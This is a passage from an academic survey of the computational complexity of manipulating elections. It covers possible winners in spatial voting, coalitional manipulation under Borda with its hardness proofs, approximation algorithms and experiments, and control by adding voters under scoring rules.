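Partial information about voters may also consist of their rough political positions. In a model that Aviram Imber and colleagues studied in 2024, the candidates' positions on each issue are known, but each voter's position is known only to within an interval. Voters rank candidates from closest to farthest. Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese report in *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* that with a single issue, such as a left-right scale, the possible winner problem is in P for all 2-valued rules. With two or more issues, it is NP-complete for k-approval whenever k is at least 3.

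In 2025 they added, for a single issue, all rules with a fixed number k of non-zero scores. One is the Eurovision Song Contest's scale, which gives 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 point to ten songs. Each voter's k favourites are neighbours on the line, so the algorithm can treat candidates as successive time slots and each voter as a job that runs for k slots in a row. In each slot, the job occupies as many machines as the points the voter gives that candidate. Candidate p can win with M points if and only if all the jobs fit on M machines and every machine is busy during p's slot. With n voters and m candidates, the running time is at most proportional to n^(1 + k + 3k²)·m³. For Eurovision's ten scores the exponent of n is 311, so this guarantee has little practical value.

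If the voters have weights, the problem is NP-complete for Borda with four candidates, even with a single issue. For a 2-valued rule, the weighted problem is in P if the rule always gives a point to at least half of the candidates, and NP-complete otherwise. When voters approve more than half of the line, they all give a point to the candidates in the middle, which leaves little to decide. For Borda with unweighted voters and a single issue, the complexity was still open in 2025.

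## Coalitions under the Borda rule, 2007 to 2011

Finding possible winners under Borda is hard, but this does not settle how hard it is to decide whether a coalition can make p win when only its own ballots are blank. The 1989 algorithm solves this problem for a single manipulator, and the results on weights and on short lists of candidates cover some larger coalitions. Nobody knew how hard the problem was for several manipulators of equal weight when the number of candidates was not fixed.

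Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, conjectured that this case is NP-hard. Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, proved the problem NP-complete for a scoring rule they had built for the purpose. They noted that researchers had by then settled the problem for almost every prominent voting rule, "with the glaring exception of Borda".

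### Why one ballot at a time is not enough

*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) uses a small election to illustrate the difficulty with two manipulators. Two sincere voters rank c > a > b > p and b > c > a > p, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and p has none. If both manipulators put p first, p finishes with 6 points. To keep any rival from passing p, they can give a at most 3 points, b at most 2 and c at most 1. These limits are the rivals' *gaps*.

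If the first manipulator ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest, as a single manipulator should, the ballot p > a > b > c brings all three rivals to 5 points. The second manipulator must then give 2 points to one of them, who finishes on 7 and beats p, who has 6. The ballots p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b would have put all four candidates on 6.

The two manipulators must each give the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 6. The gaps also add up to 6, so every rival must receive exactly as many points as its gap. A first ballot that looks sensible on its own can make this impossible.

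### Two ballots as two permutations

In 2011, Davies and her co-authors and, independently, Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, proved that the problem is NP-complete with only two manipulators. Both groups reduced from the same number puzzle. Its input is a list of q targets, each between 2 and 2q, with sum q(q + 1). The question is whether one can write the numbers 1 to q in each of two rows, in any order, so that the two numbers in each column add up to that column's target.

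For q = 4 and the targets 6, 6, 4 and 4, a solution is

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Second row | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Target | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The targets 2, 2, 8 and 8 have no solution. A sum of 2 must be 1 + 1, and each row contains only one 1, so only one of the two targets of 2 can be met. Larger puzzles can be unsolvable for much less obvious reasons. In a 2004 paper on scheduling jobs on two machines, Wenci Yu, Han Hoogeveen and Jan Karel Lenstra proved that deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete.

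Each row can serve as a ballot, with the numbers as Borda points. Davies and colleagues turn the four columns into candidates a, b, c and d, and add p and two helpers, e and f. With seven candidates, a ballot awards 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. They choose sincere ballots so that a and b lead p by 6 points, c and d lead p by 8, e leads p by 12, and f is level with p or behind.

1. Two first places give p 12 points. This only just catches e, so both manipulators must rank p first and e last.
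2. The gaps of a, b, c and d are now 6, 6, 4 and 4, the targets of the puzzle. They add up to 20.
3. The points left on each ballot are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a, b, c, d and f. The least that a, b, c and d can receive together is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 from each ballot, which is also 20 in all. So f must take both fives.
4. Each manipulator gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to a, b, c and d in some order, and each of the four must receive exactly its gap.

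The solution above becomes the ballots p > f > b > d > a > c > e and p > f > a > c > b > d > e. Any pair of ballots that elects p gives back a solution to the puzzle in the same way. Davies and colleagues set the starting totals with pairs of sincere ballots. If one voter ranks x first, f second and the rest in some order, and another ranks the rest in reverse order, then x, then f, x gains two points on f and one on each of the rest.

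The hardness proofs for weighted voters used numbers too large to write out as separate ballots. In this puzzle no target exceeds 2q, so the election stays about as manageable in size as the puzzle. But the proof needs a separate score for each number from 1 to q, so it does not work for rules with a bounded number of distinct scores.

Davies and colleagues need more sincere voters as the puzzle grows, but Betzler and colleagues need only three. They place each puzzle candidate so that its positions on the three ballots add up to a constant plus its intended gap, so a candidate with a larger gap starts with fewer points. The first ballot encodes the gap. Candidates are shifted so that no two share a place, and the other two ballots compensate for these shifts. Many dummy candidates fill the remaining places. The problem is therefore hard even with five voters, three sincere and two manipulating,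 if the number of candidates can grow.

### The boundary at equal weight

With two sincere voters instead of three, two manipulators can elect p without searching for the right ballots. Each manipulator reverses a different sincere ballot and moves p to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, and moving p up can only lower the other candidates' scores. So no rival finishes with more than 2(m − 1) points, and p has at least that many. In the four-candidate election, this method produces exactly the two ballots that worked. The same argument shows that n manipulators can always elect any candidate they like against n sincere voters.

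Shen, Tang and Deng (2020), in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, looked for the point between two and three sincere voters where the problem becomes hard. They kept two manipulators and two sincere voters but gave one sincere voter a weight w. If w is at most 1, reversing the ballots still works. For every fixed rational w above 1, the problem is NP-hard. A voter of weight 2 is equivalent to two voters with the same ballot, so the problem remains hard with three sincere voters even when two of them cast the same ballot.

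Shen and colleagues conjecture that, in the general case of several manipulators, the problem is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the sincere voters. There is still little evidence for this, and they list the complexity as open even for three manipulators with equal weights. A proof that followed the 2011 approach would need a three-row version of the puzzle. Yu, who died in 2002, believed that the proof published in 2004 extended to any fixed number of rows, but nobody had reconstructed his argument.

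### Almost solving a hard problem

In 2007, before anyone had proved Borda manipulation hard, Zuckerman and his co-authors first presented a simple greedy algorithm that nearly solves it. The manipulators vote one after another, each putting p first and ranking the rivals from lowest current total to highest. If some set of ballots would make p win, the algorithm succeeds with at most one extra manipulator. In the four-candidate election, it fails with two manipulators but elects p with three, by 9 points to 7.

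The proof tracks a group of strong rivals. The group starts with the rival who leads after the sincere votes, and keeps adding any rival that the algorithm ever ranks below a member until there are none left to add. If the group ends up with g members, they fill the last g places on every manipulator's ballot, so together they receive as few points as any ballots could give them. If p can win at all, p's total must therefore be at least the group's average. In the example, the group contains all three rivals, who finish on 7, 6 and 5 points. Their average equals p's total of 6, but the rival on 7 is still ahead of p. Most of the proof is spent showing that the highest member is always close enough to the average for one more ballot to make up the difference.

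For any election and any p, the greedy algorithm can give a wrong answer for only one coalition size, the smallest that can succeed. If that size is eight, the algorithm correctly reports failure for seven or fewer manipulators and finds a manipulation for nine or more, but it may miss one for eight. The NP-completeness of Borda manipulation comes entirely from this case.

When votes are weighted, the theorem of Zuckerman and colleagues requires that the extra manipulators together weigh at least as much as the heaviest original manipulator.

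### Rivals as jobs, places as machines

The greedy guarantee applies to Borda, but Xia and colleagues found a weaker guarantee for every scoring rule by treating manipulation as a scheduling problem. Each rival is a job whose size is the rival's lead over p, and each place below first is a machine. A rival in i-th place loses s1 − si points of its lead, so the lowest places are the fastest machines. Each ballot assigns every job to a different machine for one unit of time, and p wins if all the jobs finish before the manipulators' ballots run out.

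In the four-candidate election, jobs a, b and c have sizes 3, 4 and 5, and the machines have speeds 1, 2 and 3. The machines do 6 units of work per ballot and the jobs need 12, so at least two ballots are needed. In the winning pair of ballots, job a runs at speeds 2 and 1, job b at speeds 1 and 3, and job c at speeds 3 and 2.

A fast method already existed for the version of this scheduling problem in which a job may switch machines at any moment. In voting terms, this lets a manipulator split a ballot, casting, say, a third of one ranking and two thirds of another. If split ballots cannot elect p, whole ballots cannot either. If split ballots can, Xia and colleagues convert the schedule into whole ballots, adding at most one manipulator for each moment at which jobs switch and never more than m − 2 in total. When voters are weighted, each added manipulator has at most half the weight of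 the heaviest original one.

This guarantee is more useful when the coalition is large relative to the number of candidates. Eight extra manipulators hardly matter to a coalition of thousands in an election with ten candidates, but a method that might require 98 extra manipulators is almost useless to two committee members colluding over a hundred applicants. Xia and colleagues also prove that their analysis is tight, since whole ballots sometimes require m − 2 more manipulators than divisible ones. They left open whether a different method could do better for all scoring rules.

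### When no extra manipulator is available

Keller, Hassidim and Hazon object that an extra manipulator is a lot to allow. One more Borda ballot can move p by around m points relative to its strongest rival, and a real coalition may have nobody left to recruit. They therefore fix the number of manipulators at k and try to minimize the highest total among p's rivals.

In an election with eleven candidates, nine rivals are each 15 points ahead of p, and the tenth is so far behind that it can safely take second place on every manipulator's ballot. Three manipulators give p 30 points and must distribute 8, 7, ..., 0 among the nine rivals three times. Under the greedy algorithm, the second ballot reverses the first, which leaves the nine level again, and the third gives one of them 8 more points. Counting from p's initial score, that rival finishes with 31 points to p's 30. The manipulators can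 instead give three of the rivals 8, 3 and 2 points each, another three 7, 4 and 1, and the last three 6, 5 and 0. No rival then gains more than 13 points, and p wins by 30 to 28. Keller and colleagues extend this pattern to any number of tied rivals divisible by three, where the greedy algorithm leaves the top rival about m/3 points higher than necessary.

Their algorithm considers bundles of k scores that a rival could receive without exceeding a given ceiling. A linear program first assigns each rival a mixture of these bundles. The algorithm then picks one bundle per rival at random, in proportion to the mixture, and adjusts the picks until each score occurs exactly k times. With high probability, the top rival's total is within a constant times k·√(m log m) points of the lowest possible, so the algorithm finds a win for p if p could win by a margin of that size. This error is much smaller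 than m when k is small and m is large, so the method suits small coalitions, where needing an extra manipulator matters most.

### Testing the shortcuts

Davies and her co-authors looked for methods that do well on ordinary elections, with or without a guarantee. They first proved that the manipulators need not fill in one ballot at a time. Suppose a table gives every candidate n scores and uses each score from 0 to m − 1 exactly n times, without specifying which manipulator gives which score. The manipulators can always rearrange these scores into n valid ballots without changing any candidate's total. The proof links each candidate to the scores it holds, so every candidate and every score has n links. A theorem by Philip Hall then guarantees that one can pair each candidate with one of its own scores, using each score once. That pairing is the first ballot, and the argument repeats with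 the n − 1 scores left to each candidate.

This freedom allows two new heuristics:

- *Largest Fit* takes the largest score not yet used and gives it to the rival with the most room left.
- *Average Fit* picks the rival with the most room per score it has still to receive, and gives it the largest unused score that fits.

The tests used elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 sincere voters, a thousand for each combination. In one set, every ranking was equally likely for every voter. In the other, the sincere ballots came from an urn in which each drawn ballot goes back with many copies of itself, so that the second voter agrees completely with the first about half the time. An exact solver then had one hour per election to find the smallest coalition that could succeed. It finished for 32,502 of 32,679 elections in the first set and for all but one of 31,530 in the second. Davies,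 Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s*, give the share of these elections in which each method matched the solver:

| Method | Independent random ballots | Urn ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

In the first set, the greedy algorithm found the smallest successful coalition in 94% of elections with four candidates but only 65% with 128, while Average Fit still found it in 98% of the largest elections. On average, both algorithms' coalitions were only slightly larger than necessary. With 128 candidates and independent ballots, the smallest successful coalition averaged 9.29 members, compared with 9.31 for Average Fit and 9.63 for the greedy algorithm.

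Largest Fit did badly on the urn elections because it handles similar ballots poorly. If 720 voters all rank a > b > c > p, then 720 manipulators can elect p by ranking p first and the others in reverse order, but Largest Fit needs at least 37 more. Average Fit can also fail. In an example from Keller and colleagues, five rivals start with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points and p with none. Two manipulators can bring every candidate to 10, but Average Fit lets a rival reach 12. In their tests, with twice as many sincere voters as manipulators, the linear program tended to do better than Average Fit for small coalitions and worse for larger ones.

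The success rates leave out the 178 elections, about a quarter of one per cent of the total, that the solver could not finish. These may well include the hardest. The same heuristics did much worse on Baldwin's and Nanson's elimination rules. With five candidates and five sincere voters, Average Fit was optimal in more than 99% of Borda elections but only 76% to 80% of Baldwin and Nanson elections.

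### How often a coalition has a chance

Researchers have also studied how often a coalition can change the result at all, whatever its computing power. Xia and Conitzer answered this in 2008 for *generalised scoring rules*. Under such a rule, each ballot adds a list of numbers to a set of running totals, which may outnumber the candidates, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. These rules include positional scoring rules, Copeland, maximin and the single transferable vote.

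The coalition size needed to change the result is near the square root of the number of voters. If a million voters rank ten candidates at random, the Borda totals of two given candidates typically differ by about 4,300 points. This difference grows with the square root of the number of voters, because most of the random gains and losses cancel. Ten colluding voters can add at most 80 points to a candidate's lead by lying, so they rarely change the result. If 10,000 colluding voters put p first and spread their other points evenly, p gains about 50,000 points on each rival and almost certainly wins. With a fixed number of candidates, a coalition's chance of success tends to zero if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate, and to one if it grows faster. If voters on average favour one candidate, that candidate's lead grows in proportion to the electorate, and even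 a coalition somewhat larger than the square root is powerless.

On this view, hardly any election requires a difficult computation, because the size of the coalition is nearly always enough to tell whether it can succeed. The exceptions could be coalitions close to the threshold. For weighted voters under the veto rule, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* found that the chance of success rises smoothly around the threshold and that most instances there are also easy. The hard instances had strongly correlated votes and were almost exactly balanced, and adding one random voter usually made them easy.

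These theorems assume that voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. Xia and colleagues point out that results based on uniformly random ballots do not reflect real electorates, where some candidates are favourites and voters form opposing camps.

A better defense of computational hardness concerns small coalitions in close races. A coalition below the threshold can change the result only if the race is close, and close races are the ones people try to rig. The coalition's lack of any chance in most other elections is little evidence of how hard it is to compute a plan for the close ones. The limit theorems also let the number of voters grow while the number of candidates stays fixed, and in that setting manipulation by voters of equal weight was already in P. The 2011 proofs concern elections with a handful of voters and a very long list of candidates. Two manipulators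 on a committee therefore can't rely on a theorem about large electorates, or on an algorithm that may need a third manipulator.

The reply is logically sound, but the known hard instances are unusual elections. The reduction by Betzler and colleagues goes back to a puzzle about dividing numbers into groups of three. By their formulas, a puzzle with six numbers between 11 and 19 becomes an election with three sincere voters, 240 rivals to p and more than 300,000 dummy candidates. Hard instances also need tight gaps. With two manipulators, p can win only if, for every j, the j smallest gaps add up to at least j(j − 1), because those j rivals must share at least that many points. Betzler and colleagues prove that p can always win if each of these sums is at least 1.5·j(j − 1). The four-candidate election has gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6, the minimum for j = 3. If each gap were one point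 larger, they would sum to 9, and the two manipulators would be guaranteed a way to make p win.

Only elections between the two bounds can be difficult for two manipulators, and Betzler and colleagues doubt that their result has much practical effect. The experiments support this doubt, since Average Fit rarely failed even though the tests included electorates of four voters and lists of 128 candidates.

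## Adding voters, 2014

An organiser can change the result of an election by bringing in people who would otherwise not have voted. Get-out-the-vote drives bring in such voters, and the United States did so on a larger scale in 1971, when it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick stated this as a computational problem, which asks whether the organiser can make a chosen candidate p win by adding at most k voters from a pool whose rankings are known.

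Unlike a manipulator, the organiser can't choose how a ballot ranks the candidates. In the eleven-voter example under Borda, a single manipulator can elect a by voting a > c > b. If everyone in the pool ranks a > b > c, adding one voter leaves a on 12 points and b on 13, so the organiser needs to add two to bring them level on 14.

The fixed supply of ballots also makes some searches shorter. Borda manipulation is NP-complete even with two manipulators, but an organiser who may add two voters from a pool of 1,000 has only 499,500 pairs to try. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation*, study manipulators who can copy only ballots that others have already cast. With two such manipulators, the Borda problem is in P. Adding voters is also easy when there are few candidates, because all that matters is how many voters the organiser adds with each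 ranking. It can therefore be hard only when there are many candidates and the organiser may add many voters.

Keeping a candidate h from winning by adding voters is always computationally easy. For each rival, the organiser sorts the pool by how many more points a ballot gives that rival than h, and adds up to k ballots from the top of the list. Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, proves this for rules with two distinct scores, and the argument works for any scoring vector.

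### The easy rules

Lin also classified k-approval and k-veto for every fixed k, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues extended the result to all pure scoring rules in 2014. Adding voters to make p win is in P for these rules and any equivalent to them:

- k-approval with k at most 3
- k-veto with k at most 2
- every rule (s1, s2, 0, ..., 0), in which only the first two places earn points
- (2, 1, ..., 1, 0)

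For every other pure rule, apart from the trivial one that gives all places the same score, the problem is NP-complete.

Some of the easy cases can be solved by counting. Under plurality, the organiser adds p's supporters. Under veto, for each rival with fewer vetoes than p, the organiser adds voters who veto that rival until the numbers are equal. Under 2-approval, a voter who approves p also approves one rival, but adding such a voter never hurts p. The organiser therefore adds as many as the limit allows, which fixes p's final total, and only has to skip ballots whose other point would put a rival above that total.

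### Ballots as lines between candidates

Under 3-approval, each useful ballot gives a point to p and to each of two rivals. The organiser again adds k such voters if the pool has enough of them, so p's final total is known in advance. But each added ballot now reduces how many more points two rivals can receive without stopping p from winning.

Suppose seven registered voters have given the following points, and the organiser may add three voters. Candidate p will finish on 5.

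| | p | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points so far | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Room for more | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five unregistered voters each approve p and two rivals: a and b, a and c, b and c, c and d, and d and e. These ballots form a graph in which each rival is a dot and each ballot is a line joining its two rivals. The organiser has to pick three lines so that no dot has more lines than the number of approvals that rival can gain with p still winning.

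Candidates c and d each have room for one more point, so adding the c–d voter first fills both, and then only the a–b voter still fits. Two rivals, b and e, still have room, and the lines b–c, c–d and d–e connect them. If the organiser replaces c–d with b–c and d–e, c and d have as many points as before and the number of added voters rises from two to three. The voters a–b, b–c and d–e bring all six candidates to 5 points.

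Lin solves the problem this way for any 3-approval election. Choosing as many lines as possible without overfilling a dot is a matching problem. Matching algorithms improve a choice of lines by finding chains like the one from b to e. Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm for matching in 1965. A standard conversion adapts his algorithm to dots with room for several lines and to pairs of dots joined by several identical ballots.

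Under 2-veto, each unregistered voter can be drawn as a line joining the two rivals they veto. The organiser ignores voters who veto p, so p's number of vetoes stays the same and each rival must end up with at least that many. Suppose p has 3 vetoes, a and b have 2 each, c has 1 and d has 4. Then a and b need one more veto each and c needs two. The available lines are a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. Adding a–c and b–c is enough. Starting with a–b gives a and b the vetoes they need, but c still needs two more ballots, which makes three in all.

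This is an edge cover problem, which asks for the fewest lines that give every dot as many as it needs. Solving it means finding the most lines that can be left out, which is a matching problem. Candidate c has three lines and needs two, so the organiser can leave out one, and the same limit applies to a, b and d. The largest matching within these limits is a–b and c–d, so the organiser adds the other two ballots.

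### When first and second place differ

Rules of the form (s1, s2, 0, ..., 0) generalise 2-approval by allowing the two places that earn points to have different values. Under (3, 2, 0, ..., 0), a ballot that ranks p first gains p three points on every rival except the one ranked second, on whom p gains one. A ballot that ranks p second gains p two points on every rival except the one ranked first, to whom p loses one.

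If the organiser could use only one of these two types, a greedy method would work. The organiser would fix the number of voters to add, which determines p's final total, and then work out how many of the added ballots each rival can appear on without passing p. They would add ballots until they reached the chosen number or no remaining ballot fit within these limits. The remaining question is how to mix the two types.

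Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that only a few mixtures of ballots need to be considered. Two ballots that rank p first and different rivals second together gain p at least 3 + 1 = 4 points on every rival. Two ballots that rank p second together gain p at most 4 points on any rival, so replacing them with the first pair never hurts p. Therefore, if p can win, there is a winning choice of ballots in which either at most one ranks p second or all the unused ballots with p first have the same rival second.

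The algorithm checks both cases. In the first, it tries every choice of at most one ballot that ranks p second, then greedily adds ballots that rank p first. In the second, for each rival and each number of that rival's ballots to leave out, it greedily adds ballots that rank p second.

For other scores, the same argument compares ℓ ballots of each type, where ℓ is the smallest number for which ℓ(s1 − s2) is at least s2. It is 1 for (2, 1, 0, ..., 0), 2 for (3, 2, 0, ..., 0) and 9 for (10, 9, 0, ..., 0). The algorithm has to try all sets of up to ℓ − 1 ballots, so it slows down as s2/s1 gets closer to 1. With ℓ = 9 and a pool of 1,000 voters who rank p second behind different favourites, there are about 24 billion billion sets of eight. The running time is still polynomial, because ℓ stays the same as elections grow, but the algorithm is hardly practical. If the two scores are equal, the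 rule is 2-approval and counting is enough.

### Passing a point along

The rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) is equivalent to (1, 0, ..., 0, −1), in which each ballot adds one point to its first-ranked candidate and subtracts one from its last-ranked candidate.

The organiser first adds voters who rank p first, each time choosing one whose last-placed candidate currently has the most points. If this uses up the limit of k added voters, there is nothing left to decide. Otherwise, all these voters have been added and the only useful ballots left rank p in the middle, so p's total will not change. The organiser must then use those ballots to move surplus points from the rivals ahead of p to candidates who can gain points without overtaking p.

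Suppose p has 0 points, a has 1, b has 0 and c has −1, and the pool contains b > p > c > a and c > p > a > b. Adding the first voter takes a point from a and gives one to b, which puts b ahead of p. Adding the second voter as well takes a point from b and gives one to c, so all four candidates finish on 0.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues treat the points as a flow through pipes. A source supplies each rival with its current points, and each rival can drain up to as many points as p has into a sink. For every voter who ranks c first and a last, a pipe with room for one point runs from a to c. A standard algorithm finds a way to drain all the points through the fewest of these pipes, and p can win if and only if that number is at most k. Negative totals need a small adjustment. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2022) raise every capacity by a large constant in a closely related construction in *Insight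 into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes*.

The method works only because each ballot adds as many points as it subtracts. Under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), which is equivalent to (2, 0, ..., 0, −1), the first candidate gains two points and the last loses one. This vector still has three distinct values and gives all the middle candidates the same score, but control by adding voters is NP-complete.

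The proof starts from three-dimensional matching, the puzzle about triples behind the hardness of finding possible winners, in which q triples (x, y, z) from a list must contain every element exactly once. Every element becomes a candidate, and so does every triple T. The pool contains three voters for each T = (x, y, z):

- one with T first and y last
- one with x first and T last
- one with z first and T last

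On all these ballots, p is in the middle. The registered voters give each y one point more than p, each T the same score as p, and each x and z two points fewer than p.

For p to win, every y must come last on some added ballot, and this gives two points to the T on that ballot. T can lose them only by coming last twice, so the organiser must add its other two voters. They bring its x and its z level with p, so either would overtake p if it were in another chosen triple. Covering all the y's takes at least q triples, and there are only enough x's for that many. The chosen triples therefore contain every element exactly once. When the first score is less than twice the middle one, as in (3, 2, ..., 2, 0), a candidate loses more by coming last than it gains by coming first, and the proof works with the ballots reversed.

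The algorithm for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) also depends on the organiser being allowed to add at most k voters. An organiser who has to reach a quorum may need to add exactly k. If all the candidates are level and every unregistered voter ranks p in the middle, the added ballots have to pass points round in closed loops, so the organiser needs loops with a total length of exactly k. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that adding exactly k voters under this rule is equivalent to exact perfect bipartite matching. The input to that problem is two groups of dots with lines between them, some of which are red, and the task is to pair off all the dots using exactly a given number of red lines. A randomised algorithm from 1987 solves it in polynomial time. In 2023, after some 40 years, researchers still didn't know whether an algorithm could do so without random choices.

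Requiring the organiser to add an exact number of voters makes 3-approval harder too. Suppose p has one point and each unregistered voter approves the three elements of a triple, but not p. If the organiser must add exactly q voters, p can stay among the winners only if no element gets two points, so the q triples must solve the puzzle. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023) show that the problem of adding exactly k voters is in P for plurality, 2-approval, veto and 2-veto, equivalent to exact perfect bipartite matching for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), and NP-complete for every other pure rule except the trivial one.

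### Ballots that join three rivals

Under 4-approval, a useful ballot gives points to p and three rivals, so it can represent a triple directly. Lin's proof uses a close relative of the same puzzle. The registered voters give every element q − 1 points and p none. For each triple {x, y, z}, there is an unregistered voter who approves p, x, y and z, and the organiser may add up to q voters. If the organiser adds fewer than q, p has fewer than q points and loses to any element the new voters approve. If the organiser adds q, p has q points and each element can gain only one, so the q triples must not overlap.

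Under 3-veto, a single registered voter vetoes p and two filler candidates. Each unregistered voter vetoes the three elements of a triple. Every element needs a veto for p to win, and q added ballots contain only 3q vetoes, one for each element.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues adapt these two proofs to almost every other rule. The adapted proofs require the fourth score to be higher than the third from last for some number of candidates. Borda meets this condition from seven candidates onwards. In a pure rule, adding an entry to the vector never lowers the fourth score or raises the third from last, so once the condition holds, it holds for all longer vectors.

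The reduction uses 6q candidates and looks at the score for place 3q + 1, in the middle of the ballot. Since the fourth score is higher than the third from last, at least one of two things must be true:

- The fourth score is higher than the middle one. Then each of the first four places is worth more than any place from the middle down. The unregistered voters rank p first, the elements of a triple in the next three places, and all other elements in the lower half, roughly as under 4-approval.
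- The middle score is higher than the third from last. Then each of the last three places is worth less than any place down to the middle. The triple goes into these three places and the other elements into the upper half, roughly as under 3-veto.

Under most vectors, elements outside the triple get different scores. The reduction therefore gives each element a default position on the unregistered ballots and puts a filler candidate there on the ballots of the element's own triples. The registered ballots set the starting totals so that every element ties with p if the q added triples contain each element once, and some element beats p otherwise. Whether the scores outside the triple differ can change with the number of candidates, so the reduction checks this for each puzzle.

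A scoring vector that fails the condition gives the same score to every place from fourth to third from last, so it has at most six distinct values. Borda, Dowdall, baseball's scale and Formula 1's scale all have more than six when there are enough candidates, so control by adding voters is NP-complete for all of them.

The remaining rules have a long run of equal scores, with at most three higher places above it and two lower places below. On any ballot, most rivals get this common score. The easy rules and the hard ones differ in how many rivals get some other score on the ballots that an organiser might want to add:

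| Rule | Distinct values | Rivals with another score | Adding voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | none | in P |
| Veto, 2-approval | 2 | one | in P |
| (3, 2, 0, ..., 0) | 3 | one | in P |
| 3-approval, 2-veto | 2 | two, by equal amounts | in P |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | up to two, by equal and opposite amounts | in P |
| (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | up to two, by unequal amounts | NP-complete |
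| (3, 2, 1, 0, ..., 0) | 4 | two, by unequal amounts | NP-complete |
| 4-approval, 3-veto | 2 | three | NP-complete |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0, 0) | 3 | up to three | NP-complete |

If a ballot changes the scores of only two rivals relative to the organiser's preferred candidate p, it can be treated as an edge in a graph, and matching or flow algorithms apply as long as the two changes are equal in size. If it changes the scores of three rivals, it can represent a triple. For instance, under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0, 0), each unregistered voter ranks some x first and some y and z in the last two places. Each x starts one point behind p, each y and z starts one point ahead, and the organiser may add q voters.

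Every pure rule with four or more distinct values is hard, but rules with two or three can be easy or hard. 3-approval and 4-approval differ in difficulty even though they have the same two values. So do (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) and (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), which even have equal scores in the same places. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that the sizes of the scores, and not just their order, matter only for vectors of this kind. When the voters have weights and the list of candidates is fixed, the number of distinct values fully determines the difficulty, with two values always easy and three always hard.

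### What a pure rule can express

The hardness proof uses purity to extend the condition on the fourth score to longer vectors, and to ensure that a rule with a long run of equal scores in the middle has the same few scores for every number of candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore examined which rules are pure. They found that this depends on the kind of numbers allowed as scores, although the kind makes no difference for any single vector.

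Fractions allow more rules than whole numbers. For example, a rule could use the scores (7/4, 3/2, 1, 1/2, 1/4) for five candidates, add 15/8 at the top and 1/8 at the bottom for seven, and continue in this way. The steps between the five scores are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 1, so a whole-number version would have steps of g, 2g, 2g and g for some whole number g. Because the rule is pure, these scores cannot change when candidates are added. The outer step would therefore be g/2 for seven candidates, g/4 for nine, and would keep halving until it was a fraction, whatever the value of g.

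Allowing negative scores adds further rules. One such rule uses (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) for five candidates and (4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −4) for seven, then adds 8 and −8 for nine, so the outermost gaps keep doubling. The last score must fall without limit while the middle scores stay fixed, so no pure version of this rule can keep all its scores at zero or above.

Betzler and Dorn had set the last score to zero in every vector, which excludes a few rules, although they thought it excluded none. One excluded rule uses (8, 7, 6, 5) for four candidates, (8, 7, 6, 5, 0) for five, and adds a zero for each further candidate. With four candidates it is equivalent to Borda, so a version ending in zero would have to use (3g, 2g, g, 0). Inserting an entry into this vector cannot make the last step five times as large as each of the other three, as the five-candidate vector requires. The loss is slight, since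 any pure rule can be rewritten so that its last score is zero from some number of candidates onwards. The classification for possible winners still holds, because its proofs also cover the excluded rules.

These differences all disappear under the looser definition of purity, which treats equivalent vectors as the same. Whole-number scores are then enough to express every rule, and the resulting rules are exactly the pure rules whose scores may be negative or fractional. The dichotomy for adding voters covers this whole class, provided the vectors are computable in polynomial time.

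That last proviso also affects which rules exist. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that more computing time allows more pure rules, even if every score is 0 or 1. Under their rule, each voter approves one candidate out of three, two out of five, three out of seven and so on. With an even number of candidates, purity leaves a choice between two vectors, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) for four candidates. At each even number, the rule runs one program from a list of all possible programs and uses a vector that differs from the program's output. If the rule is allowed enough more time than the programs it runs, it differs from every rule they can compute.

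### Adding nearly the fewest voters

NP-completeness applies to the exact limit of k added voters, but an organiser may not mind going slightly over. In the 4-approval proof, for example, p needs q triples that don't overlap. With one more voter, p would finish on q + 1 points and each element could gain two points, so any q + 1 triples would work if no element is in more than two of them.

For rules with two distinct values, finding a small set of voters to add is a covering problem. A ballot that approves p but not a rival c reduces c's lead by one, and a ballot that approves both leaves it unchanged. For every rival c ahead of p, the organiser needs at least as many ballots approving p but not c as c has points of lead. Faliszewski and colleagues used this to give approximation algorithms for k-approval and k-veto, including elections with weighted voters.

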